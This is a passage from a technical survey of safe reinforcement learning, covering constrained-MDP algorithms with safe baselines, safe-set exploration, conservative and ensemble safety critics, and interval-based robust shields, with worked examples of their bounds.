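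Bura and colleagues prove that DOPE stays within the budget in every run with probability at least $1-5\delta$. At the same confidence level, its regret is at most of the order $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$. This bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, which is a factor of ten with 100 states.

The algorithms were compared in simulation, with results averaged over 20 repetitions. In one task, a device played media from a buffer and had to avoid running out, while using a fast but expensive connection in at most half of the steps on average. Both DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within this limit, but only DOPE had explored enough for its regret to level off. An algorithm without pessimistic costs learned fastest but repeatedly exceeded the limit. A less cautious baseline lowered DOPE's regret only slightly, so the exact choice of baseline mattered little in these tests. However, the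 environments were small, and the "cost" in the media task was the use of a connection rather than an accident.

### Tighter bounds

DOPE's penalty is larger than necessary because it is set as if an error in a transition probability could change the future cost by the full $H$ at every step. The total cost of a run is at most $H$, so changes that large cannot happen at every step. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to bound the expected sum of the variances over a run by $2H^2$, instead of the $H^3$ that follows from DOPE's assumption. Their algorithm, DOPE+, can therefore use a smaller penalty, and its regret bound is lower than DOPE's by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

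Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE. Its proof requires that the penalty for an action never increases as data arrive, because an increase could leave the agent with no policies that fit the budget after it had already found some. But DOPE's penalty depends on the variance in the data, so it can increase. They suggest replacing it with a somewhat larger quantity that never does.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and gives only the part of the regret that grows with the number of runs.

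| Algorithm | Regret | Initial runs on the baseline | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\Delta$ | $H^4S^3A/\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)$ | $1-\delta$ |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$ | $H^4S^2A/\Delta^2$ | $1-5\delta$ |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$ | $H^3S^2A/\Delta^2$ | $1-14\delta$ for safety, $1-16\delta$ for regret |

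The different confidence levels matter little in practice. A designer who wants 95% confidence in the safety of DOPE+ can set $\delta$ to 0.0036, which widens the error ranges only slightly because $\delta$ appears only inside logarithms. The gap $\Delta$ matters much more. Halving it doubles the regret bound and, when the gap is small, quadruples the number of initial runs on the baseline in all three algorithms.

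In a simulation with 30 steps per run and 200,000 runs, repeated five times, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and both stayed within the budget. Even without a safety constraint, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. When the gap is a fixed fraction of $H$, the regret guarantee for DOPE+ is above this limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$.

All three algorithms keep a table of states and actions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to linear function approximation, where the agent computes its estimates from a fixed set of features. The number of times the agent runs the baseline grows only logarithmically. SOOPER, a method for continuous control, also starts from a policy known to be safe, called a prior.

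### A baseline with little room to spare

A designer may supply a baseline that barely fits the budget even though much safer policies exist. Let $\rho$ be the largest gap that any policy achieves. The three algorithms above have regret bounds proportional to $1/\Delta$, however large $\rho$ is.

Zuo and Stradi address this with an algorithm called MA-OPS, which first looks for a better baseline. It picks the policy that could have the largest gap, given the data, and mixes it with the supplied baseline by the rule above. The search ends once a policy's guaranteed gap is at least half of the largest gap that still seems possible. That policy then becomes the new baseline. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every run stays within the budget, and the regret is at most of the order

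$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\Delta\rho} ,$$

leaving out the dependence on the size of the environment. With $\Delta = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a million runs, this comes to about 11,000, whereas $\sqrt{K}/\Delta$ is 100,000. The hidden constants could change these figures considerably. The bound holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from run to run.

They also prove that no algorithm that stays within the budget in every run can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The $1/(\Delta\rho)$ term comes from a noisy version of the two-environment argument. Two actions both earn a good reward, but one has a gap of $\rho$ and the other breaks the budget, and which is which depends on the environment. A policy that is safe in both environments can choose these actions with a total probability of only about $\Delta/\rho$. Each trial gives information proportional to $\rho^2$,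 because the costs are noisy and differ little. A run therefore gives about $\Delta\rho$ on average, so the agent needs about $1/(\Delta\rho)$ runs to find out which action is safe. Until then, it has to rely mostly on the baseline.

An agent with no known safe policy can only limit its safety violations. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. Early runs may exceed the budget, but the total excess stays below a constant however many runs follow. In that total, cautious runs can offset dangerous ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counts only the excesses and keeps their sum almost constant, but its regret bound grows as $K^{5/6}$. For a million runs, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}$, again ignoring constants.

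### Starting from a set of safe states

A designer may know that a few states are safe without knowing the cost of any policy. In Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent starts with a set of states known to be safe and gradually enlarges it. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent gets a noisy measurement of this value in each state it visits. It knows where every action leads and the maximum amount $L$ that the safety value can change per unit of distance.

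From the measurements, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range for every state) produces a lower bound $l(s)$ on each state's safety value. A new state $s'$ counts as safe if some state $s$ already in the set satisfies

$$l(s) - L\,\mathrm{dist}(s,s') \ge h .$$

If the lower bound in one place is 0.6 above the threshold and the value can change by at most 0.2 per metre, everything within three metres is safe.

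A state can join the set only if it is safe, the agent can reach it from the current set, and the agent can get back through states that also count as safe. Without a way back, the agent might walk into a crater with a safe floor and never get out. Suppose the robot's narrow path had fixed weak spots instead of a random chance of falling. Since the robot cannot turn round on the path, it could step onto it only after establishing that every step to the charging station was safe and that it could get back from there.

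To decide where to measure next, the agent considers the states in its set where a favourable measurement would let it add new states to the set. It takes the shortest safe route to the most uncertain of these candidates.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, a finite number of measurements is enough for it to find every state that it could safely reach and certify to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee protects every step, unlike those of algorithms that control expected cost, but it needs two assumptions that those algorithms avoid. Taking an action in a given state must always lead to the same known state, and the safety value must not change more abruptly than the designer assumed. A hidden crack in otherwise flat ground would violate the second assumption.

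The SafeMDP test used a simulated rover on a terrain model of Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a steep hill and a crater. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety limit in the test was 25. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe action. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety condition, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action. When it ignored which measurements could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

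Turchetta and colleagues gave the rover error ranges of about 1.4 standard deviations, narrower than the theorem requires, because the required ranges make the agent very cautious. Even if the statistical model is right, the lower bound of such a range is too high about 8% of the time, so the rover's clean record on this one map is partly due to the five-degree margin, tuning of the model, or luck.

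## Training a safety critic to overstate danger

DOPE gets an error range for each estimate by counting visits, and SafeMDP gets one from a statistical model. A neural-network critic usually outputs a single number with no error range, so designers change its training to make it tend to overestimate danger. Without such a change, it tends to underestimate danger, and can keep doing so long after training has moved its estimates away from their starting values.

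### Why ordinary critics understate danger

Suppose a state offers two equally dangerous actions, and the critic's estimates of their danger have independent random errors that average zero. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will on average understate the danger. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ too low. With ten equally dangerous actions, the lowest estimate is on average $1.54\sigma$ too low. The bias is smaller if the actions differ a lot in danger, because the errors then rarely change which one looks safest.

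Backups increase the bias by carrying it from one state to the next. On the robot's short route with $q = 0.01$, the true risk is 9.6%. Suppose that at each of the ten steps the robot can choose between two equally dangerous lines, and that the critic's estimates have random errors of one percentage point. Each step then lowers the estimate by about 0.56 points, and most of this reaches the start of the path. The estimated risk at the start averages 4.2%, so the route seems to fit the 5% budget. In a task that never ends, the bias can grow to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of a single backup, or 100 times when $\gamma = 0.99$.

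Many methods never compute this minimum. They train a separate policy and, when it is over budget, adjust it in whatever direction lowers the critic's estimate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that the effect is the same. They adapt an earlier proof about reward critics. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small adjustment guided by the critic, and $\pi$ the policy after an adjustment guided by the true costs. Write $\hat Q$ for the critic's average estimate of a policy's cost and $Q$ for the true average. Then

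$$\hat Q(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat Q(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\hat\pi) .$$

The first and last steps hold because each policy scores best on the measure used to optimise it. The middle step assumes that the critic's estimate for $\pi$ is not too high. If that assumption holds, the critic understates the cost of the policy it helped to train.

A shield that samples a hundred actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, can add to the problem. If the actions were equally dangerous and the errors independent, the lowest estimate would be about $2.5\sigma$ too low. But a network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so the real bias should be smaller.

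Gao and colleagues measured the critic's bias in two established methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update, and PID Lagrangian uses a feedback controller to adjust the penalty for exceeding the budget. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the true costs, which they calculated by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in both methods and across environments.

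This is good evidence of the bias, but weaker evidence of its cause. A network whose first estimates are near zero also understates costs until training raises its estimates, so comparing estimates with the true costs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Adding cost near remembered accidents

Gao and colleagues correct the bias with MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). The agent keeps a memory of unsafe states where it has incurred a real cost, and MICE adds an artificial cost in states that resemble them. The agent refreshes this memory to match its recent behaviour. It also compresses every state by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which reduces the computation needed to compare states and roughly preserves the distances between them.

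For each new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in the memory, at distances $l_1, \dots, l_{10}$, and computes

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}} , \qquad \xi = 0.001 .$$

A remembered state at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The artificial cost is therefore high only close to remembered accidents. After rescaling it, MICE includes it in the critic's training target, which becomes

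$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a') .$$

MICE adjusts the weight $\beta$ during training by comparing the critic's estimate with the discounted cost that the agent incurred in its recent runs. It raises $\beta$ if the estimate was too low and reduces it, to zero if necessary, if the estimate was too high. At the $n$th update it also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$, which makes the artificial cost fade away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is below 0.01 after about 460 updates. Because the correction is temporary, Gao and colleagues can prove that a critic stored as a table converges to the true minimal cost if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. MICE's estimates are not, however, upper bounds on that cost.

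The main tests used eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot or a car moved around hazards or within boundaries, and in the other four, a robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit. Gao and colleagues used six random seeds, and each run lasted ten million steps. MICE exceeded the cost budget much less than the methods it was compared with, with similar or better reward, and its critic's bias was close to zero. In the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training.

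A further test replaced the artificial cost with a fixed constant. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This makes sense because a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The amount by which a critic overstates danger seems to matter less than which states it does this for.

The memory is empty until the agent has entered some unsafe states, so MICE cannot prevent the first accidents. For tasks such as driving, where even those accidents are unacceptable, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

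### Conservative Safety Critics

In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues had already tried to make the critic overstate danger by changing its training objective. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), builds on conservative Q-learning, which trains an agent from a fixed dataset and keeps its reward estimates low for actions that the data do not cover. CSC reverses a sign so that cost estimates come out high instead. The critic minimises

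$$\alpha\Big(-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big] ,$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer and $y$ is the usual target from the Bellman equation. The squared difference at the end is the ordinary training loss. The first expectation has a minus sign, so it pushes up the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose. The second pushes down the estimates for actions in the buffer, which stops all the estimates from rising together. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

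CSC uses the critic in two places. While the policy is learning, a Lagrangian penalty makes it pay for estimated danger. While it is acting, the shield compares each proposed action with a threshold that moves during training,

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(p - \hat J_{\text{old}}\big) ,$$

where $p$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\hat J_{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. More failures in one batch lead to a stricter threshold in the next.

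With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.03$, this threshold is only 0.0003 after a batch without failures. In the first batch it is zero, because the algorithm initially sets $\hat J_{\text{old}}$ to $p$. If more than 3% of episodes fail, the threshold becomes negative, and no correct estimate can pass it. A neural network is unlikely to be accurate to 0.0003, so the shield probably works mostly by choosing the least risky of its hundred draws.

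Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks:

- A point-like robot and a car each had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. Each could survive 24 time steps in a trap, and the 25th was fatal.
- A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it. In a separate task, the arm had to keep a block inside a marked area.
- A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. It started from a policy that could already stand.

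The comparison methods were an ordinary learner with no constraint, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, CPO, and an agent with an ensemble of critics. Depending on the task, CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods for safe exploration, with comparable or better reward. It also reached a low failure rate sooner. Every result is an average over only four random seeds.

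A stricter limit $p$ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with $p = 0$, the agent had quite a few failures early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors at that stage. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting the agent with 1,000 records, each marked as safe or unsafe, reduced failures considerably.

### The penalty raises the average, not every estimate

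For a critic stored as a table, the minimum of CSC's objective has a simple form. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the fraction of the buffer's records in state $s$ that contain action $a$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} - 1\right) .$$

If the policy chooses an action exactly as often as it occurs in the buffer, the bracketed term is zero and the penalty does not change the estimate. The penalty therefore has little effect at the start of training, when the buffer contains only data from the current policy and the critic is least accurate.

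It also has little effect when the policy changes slowly. CSC limits each policy update to a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.01. If the buffer held only data from the previous policy, the average overstatement from one backup would be about $0.02\alpha$, or 0.01 with CSC's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$. Older data in the buffer make the overstatement larger.

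The change is never negative when averaged over the policy's choices, so the critic overstates the danger of the policy as a whole. But its estimates for individual actions can go down. Suppose the agent used to choose a safe action and a dangerous one equally often, and has since learned to avoid the dangerous one. The buffer still contains equal numbers of records for both. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and targets equal to the true risks, the formula gives the following.

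| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Share of the buffer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability under the current policy | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Change due to the penalty | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Estimate | 0.47 | −0.05 |

The average risk estimate under the policy is 0.44, far above the true average of 0.04, yet the dangerous action now has a lower estimate than the safe one. If the policy draws a hundred actions, there is a 99% chance that the dangerous one is among them, and a shield that picks the action with the lowest estimate would then execute it.

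This is an extreme example, and a neural network trained in small steps would not reach the exact minimum. CSC had fewer failures than its competitors in the experiments, so the effect cannot have dominated there. But a shield checks individual actions, and a critic that is conservative only on average can still underestimate the danger of one of them. A policy trained to maximise reward among the permitted actions may choose such actions more often.

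It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to CSC's results. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three. In the formula, the change in each estimate is proportional to $\alpha$, so a hundredfold difference should have mattered. Perhaps most of the benefit came from having a critic at all and choosing the least risky of many actions. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ would have tested this directly, but they don't report one.

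### What the failure bound amounts to

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; p + \zeta - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

The first term, $p$, is the permitted probability of failure. The second, $\zeta$, is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of samples.

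The other two terms involve the advantage of an action, which is its cost value minus the average cost value of the old policy's actions in the same state. A positive advantage means the action is more dangerous than usual. In the third term, $\eta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the new policy's advantage. The bound subtracts $\eta$ because overstating danger keeps the policy further below the limit than necessary.

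The last term accounts for the change in policy, since the critic's data come from states the old policy visited and the new policy may visit others. Here $\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence allowed in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The factor $1-\gamma$ is squared because small differences in behaviour add up over time and each can affect all later costs.

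In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\kappa$ was 0.01. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the last term is

$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140 .$$

A probability is never above 1, so the bound gives no information unless the third term cancels nearly all of this. To bring the last term down to 0.05, $\kappa$ would have to be about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$, nearly eight million times smaller than in the experiments. Learning would be extremely slow, and the smaller updates would also weaken the penalty. If the buffer holds only recent data, the overstatement shrinks in proportion to $\kappa$, faster than the last term, which shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

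The third term cannot make up for this. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give a condition under which the new policy's failure probability stays below $p$. Since they cannot know $\epsilon_C$ before the update, they use its highest possible value, 2. With their settings, the condition requires $\eta$, the amount by which the critic overstates the advantage, to be above 28. But $\eta$ cannot exceed 2, because CSC caps its estimates at 1 and an advantage therefore always lies between −1 and 1.

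The proof also assumes that every action the agent executes has passed the shield's threshold, but the shield still executes an action when all hundred draws fail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that because of this exception, the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate. They report that it holds for most of training, but they base this on failure rates in their experiments, not on the theorem.

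A smaller problem is that the theorem has the sampling error $\zeta$ shrinking in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The error in a measured failure rate normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For a policy that fails in 5% of episodes, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points after 100 episodes and 0.22 after 10,000, which is a tenfold reduction where the theorem implies a hundredfold one. The faster rate is right only if no failures occur, in which case the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/N$.

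Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the usual $1/\sqrt N$ in a later proof that if $p$ shrinks over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But they drop the third and fourth terms of the bound, which is valid only if the third is at least as large as the fourth.

CSC's last term comes from the theory behind CPO and also appears in the bounds of other methods, including MICE. Gao and colleagues used the same values of $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ with a budget of 25, so a term of 140 would again be too large to be useful. MICE's bound is tighter than CPO's by the expected total of the artificial cost, but this advantage should shrink because the artificial cost is designed to fade.

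Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, have a similar bound for offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. They train the cost critic to be pessimistic and keep the learned policy close to the one that produced the data. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$, the learned policy's cost can exceed that of the original by at most

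$$\frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} ,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the highest average advantage, in any state, of the original policy's actions over the learned policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}} = 0.01$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, this is about 1,400 even if $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is zero. The discounted total cost cannot exceed 100. In their tests on standard datasets, the method still met its cost limits consistently, so the bound is far more pessimistic than the results.

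Formulas like these show that smaller policy changes and a shorter planning horizon both reduce the risk. But with ordinary settings the formulas do not limit the probability of failure, and the evidence that these methods are safe comes from the experiments.

### Ensembles of critics

A designer can also train several critics that differ in their random starting weights, or in the data they learn from, and use the disagreement between them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Two common ways to turn an ensemble of $M$ critics into a cautious estimate are

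$$Q_C^+ = \bar Q + k\,\hat\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_C^+ = \max_{i \le M} Q_{C,i} ,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean of the critics' estimates, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation and the designer chooses $k$. Unlike CSC's penalty, neither rule can bring the estimate for an action below the ensemble's mean.

Taking the maximum over critics counteracts the underestimation caused by taking the minimum over actions. If the errors are independent, the higher of two critics' estimates is on average $0.56\sigma$ above the truth. With two equally dangerous actions, taking the higher estimate for each action and then the lower of the two results overstates the danger by $0.10\sigma$. With ten actions, the final estimate is $1.54\sigma$ too low with one critic and $0.67\sigma$ too low with two, and it takes about five critics to make it slightly too high.

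These figures are for independent errors, but the errors of critics trained on the same task are rarely independent. Gao and colleagues tried taking the maximum of two cost critics with PID Lagrangian in two navigation tasks, which reduced the understatement but did not remove it. They attribute the rest to remaining correlation between the two networks, which change slowly during training. MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs.

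In the CSC experiments, the ensemble agent had twenty critics and no conservative penalty. Its failure rate and CSC's both eventually approached zero, but CSC's got there much earlier in training.

A more recent shield takes the maximum over a whole ensemble of critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that train on many tasks in advance and then adapt to a new one without changing their weights. These agents adapt by taking their record of earlier steps and episodes as an additional input. The critics use the same record, so their estimates can also change as the agent gains experience of the task.

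Before each action, the shield calculates a margin by subtracting the highest estimate in the ensemble from the remaining cost budget. If the margin is negative, the action would probably exceed the budget, so the shield multiplies its weight by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the predicted excess, instead of blocking it. An excess of 1 reduces the weight to 37%, and an excess of 3 to 5%. For continuous actions, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them using these weights.

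This rule suits costs that build up gradually, like those in the tests, where budgets went up to 50. It would be a poor fit for a single fatal failure. If the cost is a probability, the excess cannot exceed 1, so even an action certain to be fatal would keep over a third of its weight.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the best margin available at the next step is at least the margin of the current action, minus two error terms. The first is the amount by which the critics' estimate falls short of the cost of this step plus the estimate for the next. The second comes from errors in predicting the next state. The theorem doesn't bound either term. It also covers only the action the shield has selected, and the shield sometimes selects actions with a negative margin. Kwon and colleagues therefore call the margin "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate".

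To test the shield, they added it to an existing agent called SCARED and ran the agent on five benchmarks, each with 100 unfamiliar tasks. The table gives averages for three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room with hidden obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot with a target speed | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
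| Two-legged runner with a target speed | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the other two benchmarks, where a simple robot or a car had to navigate around hidden obstacles, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded agent at first, but lower costs by the third episode for the robot and the second for the car. The shielded two-legged runner had a lower cost, but its return was also 39% lower. Its model was the least accurate at predicting the next state, which Kwon and colleagues suggest made the shield too cautious. When they varied the budget, the shielded agent exceeded it only at settings close to zero, where a small error by the critics is enough to put the agent over budget.

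### When all the critics are wrong together

Disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of error only if the critics make different errors. Suppose ten critics are each right on average. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten understate the danger of an action is about 0.1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 30%, and in those cases even the highest of the ten estimates is too low. Adding critics reduces the part of the error that differs between them but not the part they share.

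Critics can share an error because they learn from the same incomplete observations. If the path is sometimes icy and the robot has no sensor for ice, every critic learns the average danger of icy and dry crossings. Their estimates agree, but on icy days they are all too low. Adding networks or training for longer would not correct this.

The critics can also share an error because the data contain no failures. Rashid and colleagues found that ten networks gave widely varying estimates away from their training data, so an ensemble would give a useful warning there. But the robot's record of the path may contain many steps and no falls. With $q = 0.01$, the robot has a 37% chance of completing ten crossings safely. Every critic then trains on targets of zero for the path. Giving each critic a different random sample of the record changes nothing, because no sample contains a fall. Once the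 critics have fitted these data, all ten estimates are close to zero, and so are their maximum and standard deviation.

The true risk of a crossing is 9.6%. Someone who simply counted the ten safe crossings could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below 26%.

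## Shields built from intervals on transition probabilities

Counting how often each outcome occurs gives an error range that does not depend on agreement between critics. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such counts. It calculates a range for every transition probability, then computes which actions the agent may take, assuming the worst case within those ranges. This method needs only samples, whereas the shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2025 needed the exact probabilities. Its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, both during and after learning.

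### From counts to intervals

Suppose an agent has tried an action $N$ times in some state and reached state $s'$ in $k$ of those trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the probabilities of reaching $s'$ that are compatible with this count. At its upper end, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer arrivals is $\tau/2$. At its lower end, the chance of seeing $k$ or more is $\tau/2$. The interval misses the true probability at most a fraction $\tau$ of the time. With one arrival in 100 trials and $\tau = 0.05$, it runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

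If the robot beside the drop has not fallen at all, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

$$1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N} .$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, this is 3.6% after 100 steps and 0.37% after 1,000. The earlier calculations for the robot gave slightly lower bounds because the whole 5% error probability was assigned to the upper end.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that most earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality instead, which puts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\tau)/2N}$ on either side of the observed frequency. The interval's upper end is 13.6% after 100 steps without a fall, and still 4.3% after 1,000. The margin is a poor choice for rare accidents because it is the same for every probability, so it has to be wide enough for events that happen half the time, whose counts vary the most. To show that the robot's ten-step path fits a budget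 of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 70,000 trials without a fall, whereas Clopper–Pearson needs 720. The paper also reports that better intervals, together with some use of the model's structure, reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

A shield uses many intervals, and all of them have to be right. If each of $\psi$ intervals is wrong with probability at most $\tau$, then by the union bound the probability that at least one is wrong is at most $\psi\tau$. Setting $\tau = \delta/\psi$ therefore keeps the overall error probability at or below $\delta$. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error probability only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain, since the others need no interval.

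The table shows the upper bound on the robot's risk of falling if it has tried each step of the path without a fall. The last two rows are for a model with 400 transitions.

| Trials of each step | $\tau$ | One step | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.6% | 10.5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.37% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.05/400 | 9.2% | 25% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.05/400 | 0.96% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

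Dividing $\tau$ by 400 multiplies the bound for a single step by only about 2.6, because $\tau$ enters through a logarithm. After 1,000 trials per step, however, that increase puts the whole path over budget. To stay within budget, the robot would need 1,888 trials per step without a fall. If three of the trials at a step ended in a fall, about the number expected at $q = 0.001$, it would need roughly 3,200.

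These trial counts also apply to each step separately. The earlier figure of 59 crossings was calculated on the assumption that the robot knew $q$ was the same along the whole path, so it could pool its data. In a table of intervals, each position has its own count, and a safe step at one position provides no evidence about the next. The first two rows therefore give 95% confidence for the longer stretches only if a single interval covers every step. With ten separate intervals at $\tau = 0.05$, the union bound on the overall error probability is 50%.

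### Transitions the agent has never seen

The upper end of the interval stays above zero no matter how many safe trials the robot completes. This matters a great deal if the task has no fixed end. If the robot has stayed parked for a million steps without incident and $\tau = 0.05$, the interval still includes a 0.0004% chance per step that it rolls over the edge. If that chance is real, a robot that stays parked forever is certain to fall eventually. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to tossing a coin that has only ever come up tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite run of tails can settle which.

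One remedy is to give the agent the transition graph, which lists the states each action can lead to but not their probabilities. If the graph has no link from the parking space to the drop, the agent knows without any data that the parked robot's risk is zero. The graph also reduces the number of intervals. One of the test environments for Robust Shielding has 225 states and five actions, which gives at most 5,625 transitions with a known graph and 253,125 if any state could follow any other. With the larger number, the agent needs about a third more trials to get the same bound on an unseen transition.

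The other remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. The agent adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes it has seen. If the total is above $1-p_{\min}$, any unseen outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, so the agent can rule it out. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the robot could rule out falling at a given position after 368 safe trials.

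If $p_{\min}$ is wrong, this step removes real dangers from the model. Suppose the true risk of falling is 0.002 per step, which is below the assumed minimum. The robot has a 48% chance of completing 368 trials without a fall, after which the shield would treat the step as completely safe. The confidence level does not cover this error, because it was calculated assuming that such small risks do not exist. A wrong graph that omitted the fall would have the same effect. Both remedies replace data with prior knowledge about rare events, which designers may find hard to check.

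### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere in given sets. The planner treats it as a game in which the agent chooses an action, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the probabilities from the allowed set that make a violation most likely. If the true probabilities are in the sets, the true risk of any policy is at most its risk against the adversary.

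The probabilities the adversary chooses must add up to 1, so it cannot set the probability of every dangerous outcome to the upper end of its interval and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose an action on the flat ground has the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Risk from there | Interval | Observed frequency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Slides to the edge | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
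| Stays on the flat | 0 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

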